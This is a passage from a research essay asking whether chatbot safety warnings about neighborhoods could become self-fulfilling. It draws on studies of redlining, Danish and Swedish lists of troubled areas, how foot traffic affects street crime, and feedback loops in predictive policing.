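More recent work has mostly shifted attention away from the HOLC. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes an April 2025 article in the *American Journal of Public Health* that asks researchers to stress how the pursuit of profit shaped the HOLC's maps, not the other way round. *Rethinking Redlining* (2024), by the urban policy scholar Mallach, also disputes the familiar story of the maps. A newer study's abstract, reproduced in Situational Intelligence's *New-deal mortgage programmes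 benefited white borrowers disproportionately* (2026), reports that the FHA and the veterans' mortgage program had few Black borrowers in their early years but a proportionate number of foreign-born ones. The HOLC's surveyors had counted the presence of either group against a neighborhood, so if the finding holds, the barrier to federal credit was mainly race.

The evidence suggests that withholding credit made poor neighborhoods poorer, and that the HOLC's maps played a smaller part in this than their fame suggests. The grades were fairly accurate at first, and lenders and the FHA then helped keep them accurate by withholding credit.

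### Redlining and later crime

Comparisons between cities and across borders within them link the maps to crime today. *The long run effects of de jure discrimination in the credit market* (Anders, 2023) used the 40,000-resident cutoff and found that mapping a city raised its present-day crime. This citywide result doesn't show which neighborhoods have the extra crime. Anders also studied borders within cities, and *The Long-term Effects of Structural Discrimination on Public Safety* (Mitre-Becerril, 2024) cites a 67% increase in violent crime from that work.

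Mitre-Becerril's estimates are much smaller. He collected police records from 48 cities for 2014 to 2019 and compared areas about the size of a city block on either side of HOLC borders. Violent, property, low-level and weapons offenses were 10% to 32% higher on the side with the worse grade. Once he controlled for differences between the two sides from 1900 to 1930, the gap fell to about 6% to 15%. The journal version appeared in *Crime & Delinquency* in March 2026.

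He had no crime figures from before the maps, so he could control only for who lived on each side, not for how much crime there was. If the D side was already more dangerous in 1930 in ways the census didn't capture, part of the remaining gap predates the grade.

Recorded crime also depends on how heavily an area is policed and how often residents call the police, but extra policing doesn't seem to explain the gap. Arrests were no higher on the worse-graded side except for weapons offenses, where they were 22% higher, and police often discover those offenses themselves. Emergency calls were about 10% lower there, though the estimate is imprecise. If residents there call the police less often, the records understate the crime they live with.

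Another study by the same researcher, *Banks Against Crime* (Mitre-Becerril, 2025), supports the link from credit to crime. It traces how national changes in banks' lending reached neighborhoods in 27 cities, depending on which banks were active there. Burglaries fell where banks made more home loans. Because these mortgages are recent, the result shows that the mechanism is plausible but not that it operated in the 1940s.

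### From lenders to individuals

Lenders' shared standard for judging property is the part of this history that applies best to chatbots. In January 1937 a Baltimore lender wrote in the FHA's magazine that his firm judged other properties on a block by whether the FHA had insured a mortgage there. He said other institutions in the city did the same, so "the gauge is a common one". If one bank avoids a street for its own reasons, another can lend there, but if all of them use the same gauge, each has a sound reason to refuse, because a house that other banks won't finance is hard to resell.

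Pedestrians face a weaker version of the same problem, since a street feels less safe when others avoid it. Hynsjö and Perdoni conclude that a rating tool can coordinate exclusion and amplify its effects even if the prejudice behind it is much older than the tool. The same could be true of a chatbot that repeats a neighborhood's reputation to thousands of visitors, or of the lists of troubled areas that some governments now publish.

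The size of redlining's effect does not carry over to AI warnings. A family that can't get a mortgage can't buy the house, however sure they are that the street is fine, while a traveler who doubts a warning can walk down the street anyway. Refusing credit also harms residents directly, because they can't easily sell and repairs no longer pay for themselves. But Fishback, Rose and colleagues point out that savings and loan associations, which competed with the FHA, kept lending in places it wouldn't insure and adjusted the terms to the risk. People have more ways around a warning, since a street's regulars and residents need nobody's approval to keep using it.

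Redlining lasted for decades and had a federal agency's backing, yet the HOLC's maps account for less than half of the house value gap between red and yellow neighborhoods. A warning to pedestrians should move house prices far less. The two cases would be much more alike if the people reading the rating made loans or bought property. Hill describes how BiggerPockets, which advises property investors, grades neighborhoods in Cleveland and Indianapolis from A to D and colors them from green to red. An investor who skips a D neighborhood on that advice makes much the same decision as a 1930s lender who avoided red neighborhoods, as would a bank that used a chatbot's safety score in its loan decisions.

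## What official lists of troubled neighborhoods did to them

Redlining grades were tied to decisions about credit, so economists still disagree about what the grades did on their own. Since 2006, authorities in the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden have published lists of troubled neighborhoods with far fewer direct consequences, which makes these lists the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of a label alone. Being listed didn't stop anyone from getting a mortgage, and in Sweden it brought no extra police or money at first.

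Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in listed areas with the change in similar unlisted areas over the same years. If incomes rose 10% in the listed areas and 12% in the others, the estimated effect of listing is minus two percentage points. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed equally without the list, so researchers check whether the two moved in parallel beforehand.

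### Denmark's "ghetto list"

In October 2010 the Danish government announced a plan against "parallel societies" and published what it called the ghetto list. An area of public housing with at least 1,000 residents went on the list if it met two of three criteria:

- more than 50% of residents were immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants
- more than 40% of working-age adults were neither working nor studying
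- more than 2.7% of residents had criminal convictions

"Non-Western" is an official category covering most of the world outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The first list named 29 areas. The government updated the list about once a year, and Google searches for it jumped each time. Public housing makes up about a fifth of Danish homes and isn't reserved for the poor, so better-off households can choose whether to live in these areas.

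In *The Making of a Ghetto*, Govind, Melbourne and colleagues (2025) compared the listed areas with public housing that was never listed. They found good matches for only 14 of the 29 areas, because the most deprived ones had no unlisted equivalent. Over the first five years, average income in those 14 fell 2% behind the comparison areas. The share of residents with only compulsory schooling ended up 5% higher, or about two more people in every hundred. The income result is borderline statistically significant for residents overall but clearer for Danes and other Westerners, whose average income fell by 4% and wages by 8%. The researchers found no significant change among non-Western residents.

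Newcomers account for this. About as many people moved in as before, but the Danes and other Westerners among them had lower incomes and less schooling. This can make an area poorer even if no resident's income falls. If 1,000 residents each earn 200,000 kroner, and people who earn 180,000 replace 100 of them within a year, the area's average income falls by 1% that year.

Some existing residents also earned less after the list came out. Govind and colleagues tracked people who had lived in the listed areas beforehand, including those who later moved away, and found that the wages of Danes and other Westerners fell by 7% compared with those of similar people from unlisted areas. Among those who stayed, more went a whole year without work, and the increase was mostly among people who were already poor and often out of work. This effect peaked within two years, while the mix of neighbors took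 about four years to change, so worse-off neighbors are unlikely to have caused it. The researchers suspect that employers rejected applicants because of their address, or that residents expected this and applied for fewer jobs. They quote a researcher at Aarhus University who says some young men put a different postcode on their applications.

Danes and other Westerners who moved out of listed areas had about 4% less income, or 9,800 kroner a year, than people who moved out of comparable areas. Govind and colleagues treat this as the price people would pay to escape the label, but the number leaving didn't rise, as it should have if people were buying their way out. Those who left also moved to buildings where incomes were 3% lower than in the buildings other movers chose. The researchers think landlords may have discriminated against them, in which case the label imposed part of the 4%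 loss on them.

The Danish government justified its list by saying that the areas on it were culturally cut off from Denmark, and the list also seems to have made that claim truer. Foged, Freitas-Monteiro and Hasager (2025), in *Harsh Rhetoric and Cultural Identity*, compared areas just over the cut-offs with areas just under them, which should differ in little except the label. Non-Western parents in the listed areas gave their children more foreign-sounding names and became less likely to enroll young children in public childcare. Residents also held more traditional views about gender and were less likely to follow Danish news. In 2017 the effect on names was still about two-thirds of its original size. Non-Western residents' work, income and crime did not change.

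### Why convictions fell in the same areas

The best evidence that listing helped also comes from Denmark. Damm, Hassani and Sørensen (2025), in *Place-Based Policies in Deprived Neighbourhoods*, divided the listed areas into small neighborhoods and matched these with similar ones elsewhere, which let them cover 25 of the 26 areas on the first official list of January 2011. They followed everyone who had lived there at the end of 2009 and found that a resident's yearly chance of a criminal conviction fell by 7.9% to 9.5%, or from about 19 people convicted a year per 1,000 residents to 17. The fall was still there eight to ten years later. It came mostly from people with a recent conviction, who reoffended less.

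The researchers counted convictions of people from the area, wherever they had committed the crime, so this doesn't show that the streets became safer. The share of convicted people living in the listed neighborhoods fell by 12.5% in the first four years, but the effect then disappeared. By 2019 about 57% of the original residents had moved away, and the program seems to have done little to reduce crime among those who replaced them.

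Incomes and convictions can both fall because the two changes mostly concern different people. An area can attract poorer newcomers while its former offenders do not reoffend. Govind and colleagues also found a fall in crime, though their estimate was imprecise. The employment findings are harder to reconcile. Damm and colleagues found no increase in the share of existing residents who were neither working nor studying, and their strictest estimate rules out a rise of more than about 0.9 percentage points. Part of the explanation may be that they averaged over all residents, while the job losses in the other study were among Danes and other Westerners, only about half of the people it followed.

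The studies also disagree about whether the Danish list was only a label. Damm and colleagues list 32 measures that came with it, including more visible policing, faster handling of cases against young offenders, help for teenagers looking for jobs, and job centers. The government also set aside €24.1 million a year for building improvements, a little under €1 million per area. Govind and colleagues consider the measures modest and say that no major rebuilding took place before 2018. They argue that because the measures were meant to help, the label alone probably did more harm than they measured.

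Damm and colleagues can't separate the effect of the label from that of the measures, or the effect of one measure from another. But convictions fell almost at once, before building work could have had much effect, which suggests that the police and the youth programs were responsible. More police officers would also catch a larger share of offenders, so actual offending may have fallen further than convictions did. The gain was expensive, at roughly €294,000 to €365,000 per conviction prevented, or €39,000 to €49,000 without the building work. These figures leave out the cost of the national police plan.

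Calling a place a ghetto seems unlikely to make former offenders commit fewer crimes. Probably the money and the police reduced convictions, while the label discouraged better-paid people from moving in. Sweden published a list in 2015 without adding police, so it provides a better test of the label alone.

### Sweden's police list

In December 2015 the Swedish police published an internal report that named and mapped 55 troubled neighborhoods. They had previously kept such information private, and seem to have released it to be more open after a 2013 scandal over a police register of Roma families. They have updated the list every two years. A neighborhood's place on it depends on its poverty and on local officers' judgment of how much crime affects life there.

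That judgment blurs the line between listed and unlisted places. In *Swedish conditions?*, Gerell, Puur and Guldåker built a statistical model of the listed places that classified 39.8% of the map squares they studied differently from the police. These differences are not necessarily mistakes, since officers may know about gangs that statistics miss. But the police listed some places and left out others with similar statistics. This is close to Biggs's idea of an arbitrary belief, one that could easily have been different.

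*Effects of Neighborhood Labeling on Student Performance and Sorting* (Domínguez, Grönqvist and Santavirta, 2025) found that the list came with little except publicity. The police stations nearest to the listed neighborhoods did not gain staff or hours, and neither did the schools there. The paper describes a television report on the town of Borlänge, where the police responded by sending two officers on foot on Tuesdays from nine to three. In 2017 the police shortened the patrol by starting it at noon.

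The press reacted much more strongly. Domínguez and colleagues used a database that scores the tone of news articles to compare coverage of the listed neighborhoods with coverage of a random set of others. Before the report, the listed neighborhoods ranked about 10 percentile points higher for negative tone, a gap that was not statistically significant. By the end of 2019 the gap was about 50 points. The number of articles about "troubled neighborhoods" peaked with each new edition of the list and did not follow the number of articles about crime.

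Conviction rates hardly moved. Rates in listed and unlisted neighborhoods ran in parallel before the report and after it, until 2019. This compares raw rates, and convictions miss any crime that the police didn't solve. Still, it suggests that several years of bad publicity alone did not visibly raise crime, and supports the view that Denmark's fall in convictions came from the police and the programs.

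Teenagers did change where they went to school. Swedish pupils apply to high schools at about 16, and the schools must admit them by grades alone, regardless of address. Grades in the listed neighborhoods did not change after the report, but pupils there enrolled in high schools 6.4% farther from home, or about 320 meters farther for a school five kilometers away. These schools were also slightly worse, by 0.043 standard deviations on an index of pupils' grades. This second result is weak because it is only borderline significant in the main analysis and not significant in the two alternatives.

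The drop in school quality was about three times as large for pupils from better-off families. In a separate survey of ninth graders, pupils who had educated parents and went to school in listed neighborhoods became less likely to feel that they were treated fairly or that effort pays off. The researchers think these pupils may have heard more about the list. Their parents didn't move more often or earn less than before, whereas some Danes in listed areas lost work. One possible reason for the difference is that the Danish list named specific housing estates, which an employer could recognize from an address.

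Several French studies also found that families avoid schools with an official label, even when the label brings extra money. Govind and colleagues recount that France gave extra funds to schools in poor districts, and wealthier parents responded by moving their children to private schools or to public schools outside the zones. *Neighbourhood stigma and place-based policies* (Koster and van Ommeren, 2023) cites one of these studies, which found that schools in the designated areas lost pupils compared with schools in neighborhoods just above the poverty cut-off. Parents apparently took the funding as a sign that something was wrong with the school.

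### House prices in Sweden and the Netherlands

Home buyers, like the lenders of the 1930s, have to consider how easily a house would resell, so prices reflect both what people think of a place and what they expect others to think. *What's in a Label?* (Andersson, Blind and colleagues, 2023) studied this for the Swedish list by comparing listed neighborhoods with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unlisted neighborhoods chosen to match their prices before 2015.

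In the first year after an area was listed, homes there sold for 3.7% less than the comparison predicted. After six years the gap was 6.5%, or 130,000 kronor on a 2-million-kronor apartment. The effect was larger where more residents belonged to minorities. According to Uppsala University's *Police report on ‘vulnerable areas’ affect housing prices* (2026), prices didn't change in some areas but dropped substantially in others. The researchers can't fully explain the differences, but the amount of local press coverage seems to have mattered.

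A self-confirming rating would produce this widening gap if lower prices brought in poorer residents and their arrival lowered prices further. But the police reissued the list every two years, and the new headlines each time could have widened the gap without any change in the neighborhoods. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing who bought the homes.

A Dutch law lets cities stop people without jobs from moving into public housing in certain neighborhoods. Rotterdam first used it in 2006, and other cities followed about ten years later. The law came with no investment, and the press covered the chosen neighborhoods widely. Koster and van Ommeren compared homes within 100 meters of the neighborhood borders, on both sides. Prices on the two sides were about the same before the law took effect, but afterward homes inside the border sold for about 3% to 5% less.

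If the law itself affected prices, it should have raised them, because it slightly reduced the share of residents without work. Koster and van Ommeren also find it unlikely that buyers learned something true about the neighborhoods from the announcement. Buyers would have had to be wrong about one side of a border and right about the other, although conditions on the two sides were nearly the same. The remaining explanation is the neighborhoods' new reputation. Koster and van Ommeren call the evidence for this suggestive, because they ruled out other causes but did not measure stigma directly.

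Comparing the two sides of a border also has a weakness, because the price gap between them may not equal the total loss. If buyers who turn down a house inside the line buy one across the street instead, prices outside the line go up. A 2% fall on one side and a 2% rise on the other would then look like a 4% loss. If the bad reputation spreads across the border, both sides lose value and the gap understates the harm.

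Koster and van Ommeren found similar price drops at the borders of two other Dutch programs. One of these improved public housing in 83 neighborhoods, and their earlier study had found that the program raised nearby house prices. As with the Danish police plan, the investment seems to have helped while the label did harm.

The loss of a few percent is much smaller than the redlining estimates, but larger than the fall in nightly prices after a warning in an Airbnb review. A chatbot's warnings might affect house prices less than an official list does, because the list is public. A seller knows that buyers have seen the list, while a buyer warned in a private chat has little reason to worry about what the next buyer will think. That could change if people came to assume that everyone asks a chatbot first.

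None of these studies measured visitor numbers or shop revenue, so they can't show whether listing a neighborhood would cause its cafés to close. *Consequences of Becoming a Vulnerable Area*, a project description from the Swedish economics institute IFN, includes the effect on local businesses among its research questions.

### After an area leaves the list

Few neighborhoods leave a list for good, which makes it hard to study whether their reputations recover afterward. By 2019, the police had removed only three of the 55 neighborhoods on the first Swedish list and had added nine others. In Denmark, 11 of the 29 areas appeared on every list through 2018, and many of the others dropped off for a year or two and then returned.

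Until 2014, the Danish government judged employment and convictions by four-year averages, which kept areas on the list after they had improved. Suppose an area stayed listed only because of its conviction rate, and that rate fell from 3.2% to 2.3% and stayed there. After two years the four-year average would still be 2.75%, above the 2.7% cut-off, so the area would stay listed until the third year. With a two-year average, it would come off after the second. The government switched to two-year averages in 2014 after complaints that areas took too long to get off the list.

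In the same revision, the government added two criteria, the share of residents with little schooling and average income compared with the region, according to Foged and colleagues. Govind and colleagues found that the list had made both worse. From then on, a listed area could in principle fail a criterion partly because of its earlier listing, which would complete a feedback loop. An income loss of 2% would make the difference only for areas close to the cut-off, and no study has checked whether this happened to any of them. The list had no clear effect on the share of non-Western residents or the share out of work, and convictions fell, so the original criteria were unlikely to create such a loop.

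The main studies, by Govind and colleagues and by Domínguez and colleagues, can't show whether stigma fades, because they count an area as labeled for the whole period even if it came off the list. Domínguez and colleagues say there is only weak evidence of recovery in earlier research on the French school zones by the economists Garrouste and Lafourcade. Damm and colleagues read the same research more optimistically and describe the stigma as not persistent.

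The best sign that removing a label helps comes from an American study of estate agents' wording rather than an official list. In *The Impact of Labels on Real Asset Valuations*, Demyanyk, López and Tzur-Ilan found that when neighborhood labels disappeared from property descriptions, appraised values, sale prices and rents rose in minority neighborhoods. Prices rose more than rents, which suggests that buyers had become more optimistic about these neighborhoods' future.

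In that case, the label disappeared from the place where buyers were looking. But a neighborhood that comes off a police list still appears in years of newspaper articles, and a buyer who searches for it, or asks a chatbot trained on those articles, may never find out that the police removed it.

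## Whether fewer visitors make a place more dangerous

Bad reviews, news coverage and official lists can make a neighborhood lose visitors, money and better-off residents. But a safety warning comes true only if the streets also become more dangerous, and researchers have long disagreed about whether that happens when people stay away. Emptier streets have fewer witnesses but also fewer people to rob.

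### Witnesses and targets

In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), the urban writer Jane Jacobs argued that ordinary people do more than the police to keep the peace on a sidewalk. A safe street needs "eyes upon the street", especially those of shopkeepers and residents who feel that the street is theirs. It also needs a fairly steady stream of walkers, who watch the street themselves and give people indoors something to look at. Shops, bars and restaurants help because they give both residents and strangers a reason to be there.

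Jacobs also described the loop, writing that people who fear a street use it less, "which makes the streets still more unsafe". She allowed that some people will feel unsafe anywhere, but thought most people who avoid a bad street after dark are showing common sense. Her loop therefore starts from real danger, but avoidance advice could start the same loop on a street no more dangerous than its neighbors.

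Criminologists often describe the same problem using routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. It holds that a crime is most likely when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is around. *Routine activity effects of the Covid-19 pandemic on burglary in Detroit* applies the theory to March 2020, when owners and customers left business districts and shops became easy to break into. But on a street, the same person can be both guardian and target. A stranger walking 20 meters behind a student may scare off a robber or get robbed, so the theory doesn't predict whether a street with fewer walkers has more crime.

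Liska and Warner (1991), in *Functions of Crime*, argued that avoidance reduces crime. In their model, robberies frighten people into keeping to safe places and times, which leaves offenders fewer opportunities. This negative feedback loop limits the rise in robbery. If they are right, a warning tends to make itself false, like Merton's suicidal prophecy. Their model fitted survey data from 26 American cities in 1973 and 1974, but comparing whole cities gives only weak evidence about what happens when visitors move from one street to the next.

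Crime fell by 37% across 27 cities in 23 countries after governments told people to stay at home during the pandemic, according to a study summarized in *COVID-19, new challenges to human safety*. That figure is based on the number of crimes, and far fewer people were outside to suffer them, so it doesn't show that the risk to each person outside fell.

### How the denominator decides the answer

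Suppose a street has 365,000 visits a year, including residents' own walks, and 10 robberies. A warning then spreads, visits fall by 30%, and robberies fall by 10%. None of the 2,000 residents of the surrounding area moves away.

| Measure | Before the warning | After the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 365,000 | 255,500 | −30% |
| Robberies | 10 | 9 | −10% |
| Robberies per 1,000 residents | 5.0 | 4.5 | −10% |
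| Robberies per million visits | 27 | 35 | +29% |

The police can truthfully report fewer robberies even though anyone who still walks there runs a higher risk than before. The last row shows risk per visit, which is the number of crimes against people in a place divided by the number of visits to it. It rises whenever crimes fall by a smaller percentage than visits do. The risk is still small in absolute terms. Someone who walks the street every night has about a 1.0% chance of being robbed in a year before the warning and about a 1.3% chance after it.

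Jacobs could therefore be right about this street, and so could Liska and Warner. Avoidance reduced the number of robberies, as Liska and Warner would expect, but it made each walk more dangerous, as Jacobs would expect.

Something similar happened across the United States in 2020. Massenkoff and Chalfin (2022), in *Activity-adjusted crime rates show that public safety worsened in 2020*, divided robberies and assaults in public places by the time people spent there, which they estimated from phone locations and a survey of how people spent the previous 24 hours. In April 2020 these crimes were more than 30% below their level of a year earlier, but the risk per hour in public was 40% higher, according to Penn Today. From March to December, public violence fell by 19% and the risk rose by about 14%, which implies that time in public fell by about 29%. The estimated rise in risk ranges from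 15% to 30% depending on the data. In City Journal's *Lower Rate, Higher Risk*, Chalfin reports just over 9 street crimes per million hours in public in 2019 and about 11.5 in 2020.

Chalfin and colleagues checked several other explanations for the higher risk. Victims did not become noticeably more likely to report crimes, the people who still went out did not come from groups that suffer more crime, and the risk rose even within the same neighborhood. But Chalfin told Penn Today that they make no claim about the cause. Possible causes include fewer eyes on the street, frustration over the pandemic, changes in policing and a loss of trust in institutions. The study is strong evidence that crime counts and risk can move in opposite directions, but weak evidence that empty streets made people less safe.

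Few of the systems that rate places measure risk per visit. Citizen's alerts and SketchFactor's pins count incidents. Police statistics usually give crimes per resident, as do the figures that Nguyen and Lin compared with chatbots' ratings. Denmark's ghetto list also divided by residents, but it counted convicted residents, not crimes committed in the area. Chatbots don't calculate a rate unless their software supplies one. The share of Airbnb reviews that mention danger comes closer to measuring risk per visit, because nearly every review represents a stay. Subway systems can measure it properly because they count their riders. In New York, subway crime fell during the pandemic while crime per rider rose, according to How to Justice's *Crime went down during the pandemic but cities got more dangerous*.

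Whether crimes are divided by residents or by people present matters even if nobody is avoiding a neighborhood. *Ambient Density and Urban Crime* (Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet, 2025) used smartphone locations to estimate how many people were in each part of Chicago at each hour. In the Loop, the city's downtown, the rate of crimes against people is more than twice as high per resident as per person present. In residential areas, where many people are away during the day, crimes per resident understate the risk. The two measures differ by about 40% on average. An app that divides by residents will therefore tend to warn people off downtown and reassure them about quieter places.

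### Testing whether people make a street safer

Simple comparisons between areas give conflicting answers. *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (2022) describes a study of London phone data in which areas with a higher share of visitors had less crime. *Human Mobility in Large Cities as a Proxy for Crime* (2016) estimates that an area with twice as many people passing through has about 2.2 times as much property crime, or 11% more per person. Both comparisons are hard to interpret. Busy areas have more shops to steal from, and people avoid places they already know are dangerous, so a dangerous street would be quieter even if crowds protected nobody.

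Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet avoided this problem by looking for changes in the number of people in an area that had nothing to do with crime. About a third of the people in Chicago during the day live outside the city, and visitors from different places come at different times and go to different areas. Minnesotans, for example, arrive in large numbers in December, while Californians don't. The researchers used these patterns to predict how many people each small area would have in each month and part of the day, then checked how crime changed with the predicted number. The method would fail if, say, Californians skipped February because they knew downtown was especially dangerous then.

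When 1% more people were present, the police recorded 0.63% more assaults and 0.75% more robberies and street thefts, so each person's risk fell by 0.37% for assault and 0.25% for robbery and street theft. The number of homicides hardly changed, so each person's risk of homicide fell by about 1%, though this estimate is less certain because homicides are rare.

Visitors might differ from locals in how often they suffer, commit or report crimes, so the researchers also studied 498 temporary closures of elevated rail stations for maintenance. A closure cut the number of people nearby by about 5%. During the closures, the number of robberies and street thefts barely changed, so the risk to each remaining person rose by about 1.1% for every 1% drop in people.

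The two estimates give quite different results for the street in the table. If 30% fewer people came, the estimate from visitor patterns implies 23% fewer robberies and a 9% higher risk per person, while the estimate from station closures implies 3% more robberies and a 47% higher risk. The invented example's 29% rise in risk lies between them. The estimate from visitor patterns, which the researchers also prefer, is probably the better guide because a warning acts mainly on visitors and over months. But both estimates come from changes much smaller than 30%.

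Policing doesn't seem to explain the protection. Chicago had slightly fewer officers on patrol in an area when it was busier, perhaps because commanders send them to quieter and riskier places. Bystanders probably also report more of the crimes they see, which would make busy places look more dangerous than they are.

The researchers then estimated that if everyone in the Chicago area who could work from home did so, about 39% of workers, the risk of crime to each person in the Loop would rise by 7.7%. This estimate leaves out the effect of the extra crime keeping shoppers away, which Fe and Sanfelice had already measured in the same city. Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet conclude from the two studies that neighborhoods can enter "vicious (or virtuous) cycles". They did not estimate the whole cycle, so they can't say how far it would go before it stopped.

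### Parked cars and empty homes

Emptier streets tend to have fewer robberies because there are fewer people to rob. Theft from parked cars and houses is different because the people who might see the thief are usually not the ones who would lose something. Having fewer passers-by or neighbors could therefore increase both the number of these thefts and the risk.

*Going to Pot* (Chang and Jacobson, 2017) found that crime rose near medical marijuana dispensaries that closed in Los Angeles, compared with the areas around those that stayed open. If dispensaries attracted crime, the closures should have reduced it. On June 7, 2010, the city ordered about 70% of its nearly 600 dispensaries to close. Which ones had to close depended largely on whether they had filed a form during a few weeks in 2007, and crime around the two groups had been similar before the order. The increase was largest and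 clearest for theft from vehicles. It faded quickly with distance and was gone within four weeks, as dispensaries challenged the orders in court and began to ignore them.

The result could have been specific to marijuana shops, which often employ guards. So Chang and Jacobson repeated the test on restaurants in Los Angeles County that health inspectors had closed temporarily, and found nearly the same pattern. A failed health inspection gave police no reason to change their patrols. Thefts from vehicles rose by up to 30% within a quarter of a mile of a closed restaurant, according to USC Today's *Shuttered businesses linked to a rise in property crimes*, and the effect disappeared when the restaurant reopened. The effect was largest in areas with little foot traffic, where a single restaurant may attract most of the people on the block.

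According to LAist, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published an early version of the dispensary study that found reported crime had risen by 60%, and later retracted it. The 2017 results come from a later analysis, and the restaurant test independently supports them.

Residents can protect a street too. *Do Remote Workers Deter Neighborhood Crime* (Matheson, McConnell and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,837 neighborhoods in England and Wales before and after the pandemic made working from home common. Burglary fell by about 4% more where the share of residents whose jobs could be done from home was 9.5 percentage points higher, and the difference lasted through 2022. In London, where the data included the times of crimes, the whole effect came during weekday working hours. The effect in the early morning and early evening came mostly when it was light. Vehicle crime fell by a similar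 amount, but theft from people and robbery did not.

These results concern people at home, not visitors, and an occupied house deters burglars even if nobody looks out of the window. In Chicago, having more people in an area had no clear effect on burglary. A warning that only keeps travelers away might therefore leave burglary unchanged. A warning would matter more if residents also began to leave.

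### Closed shops and vacant buildings

Losing visitors can also make a street more dangerous indirectly, by forcing the businesses that kept it lit and watched to close. When businesses in Los Angeles closed temporarily, crime rose quickly, but it fell again as soon as they reopened. The effect could last longer when a café closes for good, because the unit may stay empty for years.

Shops seem to protect one another. Rosenthal and Urrego (2023), in *Eyes on the Street, Spatial Concentration of Retail Activity and Crime*, divided New York City into squares 0.2 miles wide and measured how tightly shops clustered in each. The most clustered quarter of squares had at least 9.4% less property crime than the least clustered quarter, after adjusting for foot traffic, the number and kind of jobs, building values and many other factors. Police also stopped 12.1% fewer people in the most clustered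 quarter. If this is right, a shop that closes in the middle of a row leaves its neighbors less protected even if they keep all their customers.

Rosenthal and Urrego acknowledge that they had no natural experiment, so some unmeasured feature of these blocks might both attract shops and discourage thieves. They compared day with night, and 2018 with the first two weeks of the 2020 lockdown, to see whether the protection depended on crowds or visibility. It seems to depend on both. The lockdown comparison is more useful for avoidance advice, because the lockdown removed shoppers but left the streets as easy to see as before.

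Empty buildings also appear to raise crime. *Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* (2025), named for the idea that visible neglect invites crime, includes data from Chicago and New York. It estimates that abandoned buildings have a substantial effect on crime, more so in Chicago. The increase in crime density was highly localized, so a boarded-up shop affects its own block more than the whole neighborhood. An earlier New York study by Ellen, Lacoe and Sharygin found that crime rose on blocks with recently begun foreclosures. Rosenthal and Urrego think the likely reason is that owners neglect or leave these properties, although foreclosure also brings other trouble to a household.

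*Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* also estimates that places that draw foot traffic, such as transit stops, raise crime. This may not count against Jacobs, because the analysis doesn't divide crimes by the number of people who use those places. Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet warn that a new shop brings more people and so more recorded crimes, and they expect that dividing by the number of people present would often reverse the conclusion.

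Some businesses do increase crime, however. Twinam's *Danger Zone* uses Chicago's 1923 zoning code to estimate how businesses affect crime today, since places zoned for business then still tend to have businesses. Businesses led to more street crime nearby, especially liquor stores and late-night bars, but the effect was smaller where more people lived. On the invented street near the station, closing the café and closing one of the two bars could therefore have opposite effects on crime.

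### Where avoidance raises the danger and where it lowers it

The Chicago data suggest that avoidance does the most harm on streets that are already fairly quiet. Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet split the city's areas into five groups by how busy they usually are, and found that extra people reduced risk most in the quiet and moderately busy groups and least in the busiest. If a tenth of the people on a side street stay away, someone walking there may lose the only other person within sight, whereas the same drop in a downtown square can have little effect on anyone's safety.

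They also found stronger protection in areas with more social capital, a measure that combines civic engagement, community participation and how alike residents are. Income and unemployment made no clear difference. This fits Jacobs's view that onlookers help most where people feel responsible for a street. The same warning could therefore reduce safety more in a close-knit neighborhood than in an equally poor one where people don't know each other.

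Avoidance is more likely to reduce danger where the crime depends on a crowd. In Chicago, the risk of being pickpocketed rose as an area got busier. When the pandemic kept people at home in Sweden, pickpocketing fell more than any other crime studied, while robberies of individuals showed no discernible change, according to *Minor covid-19 association with crime in Sweden*. A warning about pickpockets at a packed market could therefore make the market safer for those who still go. A warning about a strip of late-night bars may do the same if it keeps away people who would have got into fights there, though nobody has tested that.

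The time of day is a bigger uncertainty, because most avoidance advice is about walking after dark. Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet found that people protected one another more by day than by night, which makes sense if witnesses need to see. Their estimates based on visitors also leave out the hours from midnight to 6 a.m. During those hours, one fewer passer-by might make hardly any difference, or might leave nobody there to call for help.

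The number of people who comply matters as much as the kind of street. If a chatbot's warnings cut visits to a street by 5%, the estimate from Chicago's visitors implies that the risk of robbery or street theft for everyone else would rise by about 1.3%, too little to notice amid the ordinary year-to-year variation in crime. The danger would rise a lot only if many more people stayed away, or if lost trade closed shops permanently.

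## How the data returns to the rating: lessons from predictive policing

Losing visitors affects a street's next rating only through the records the street leaves, such as crime reports, reviews and news stories. Predictive policing is the best-studied case of such records feeding back into a rating. Software forecasts where crime will happen, commanders send officers there, and the crimes they record go into the next forecast. Researchers can analyze this loop mathematically because one of the main vendors, the American company PredPol, published its method.

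PredPol's software divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and gives each one a background rate of crime. Every new crime raises the forecast for its square for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and then the effect fades:

forecast for a square = background rate + sum of the boosts from past crimes, each shrinking with age

The software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that the software therefore predicts where the police will record crimes, which may not be where crimes happen.

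### An urn with two colors

Ensign and colleagues modeled the loop with colored balls in an urn. A town has one patrol officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to each area's recorded crimes. Each morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the area it represents that day. If the officer discovers a crime, one more ball of that color goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the town's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

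These rules are generous to the police. The officer has no prejudices and finds crime in each area at exactly its true rate. The goal is only to match patrols to crime, so that an area with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the patrols.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, so each should get half the visits. If the officer chose an area by tossing a coin every day, the records would soon show that the two were alike. The urn doesn't settle at an even split, because whichever area gets more visits also gets more new balls. The final split depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, A's final share averages 60% and usually lands between 50% and 70%, although A has no more crime than B. A bigger archive makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't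 move the average closer to 50%. With 6,000 red balls and 4,000 black ones, A's share stays within about a point of 60% forever.

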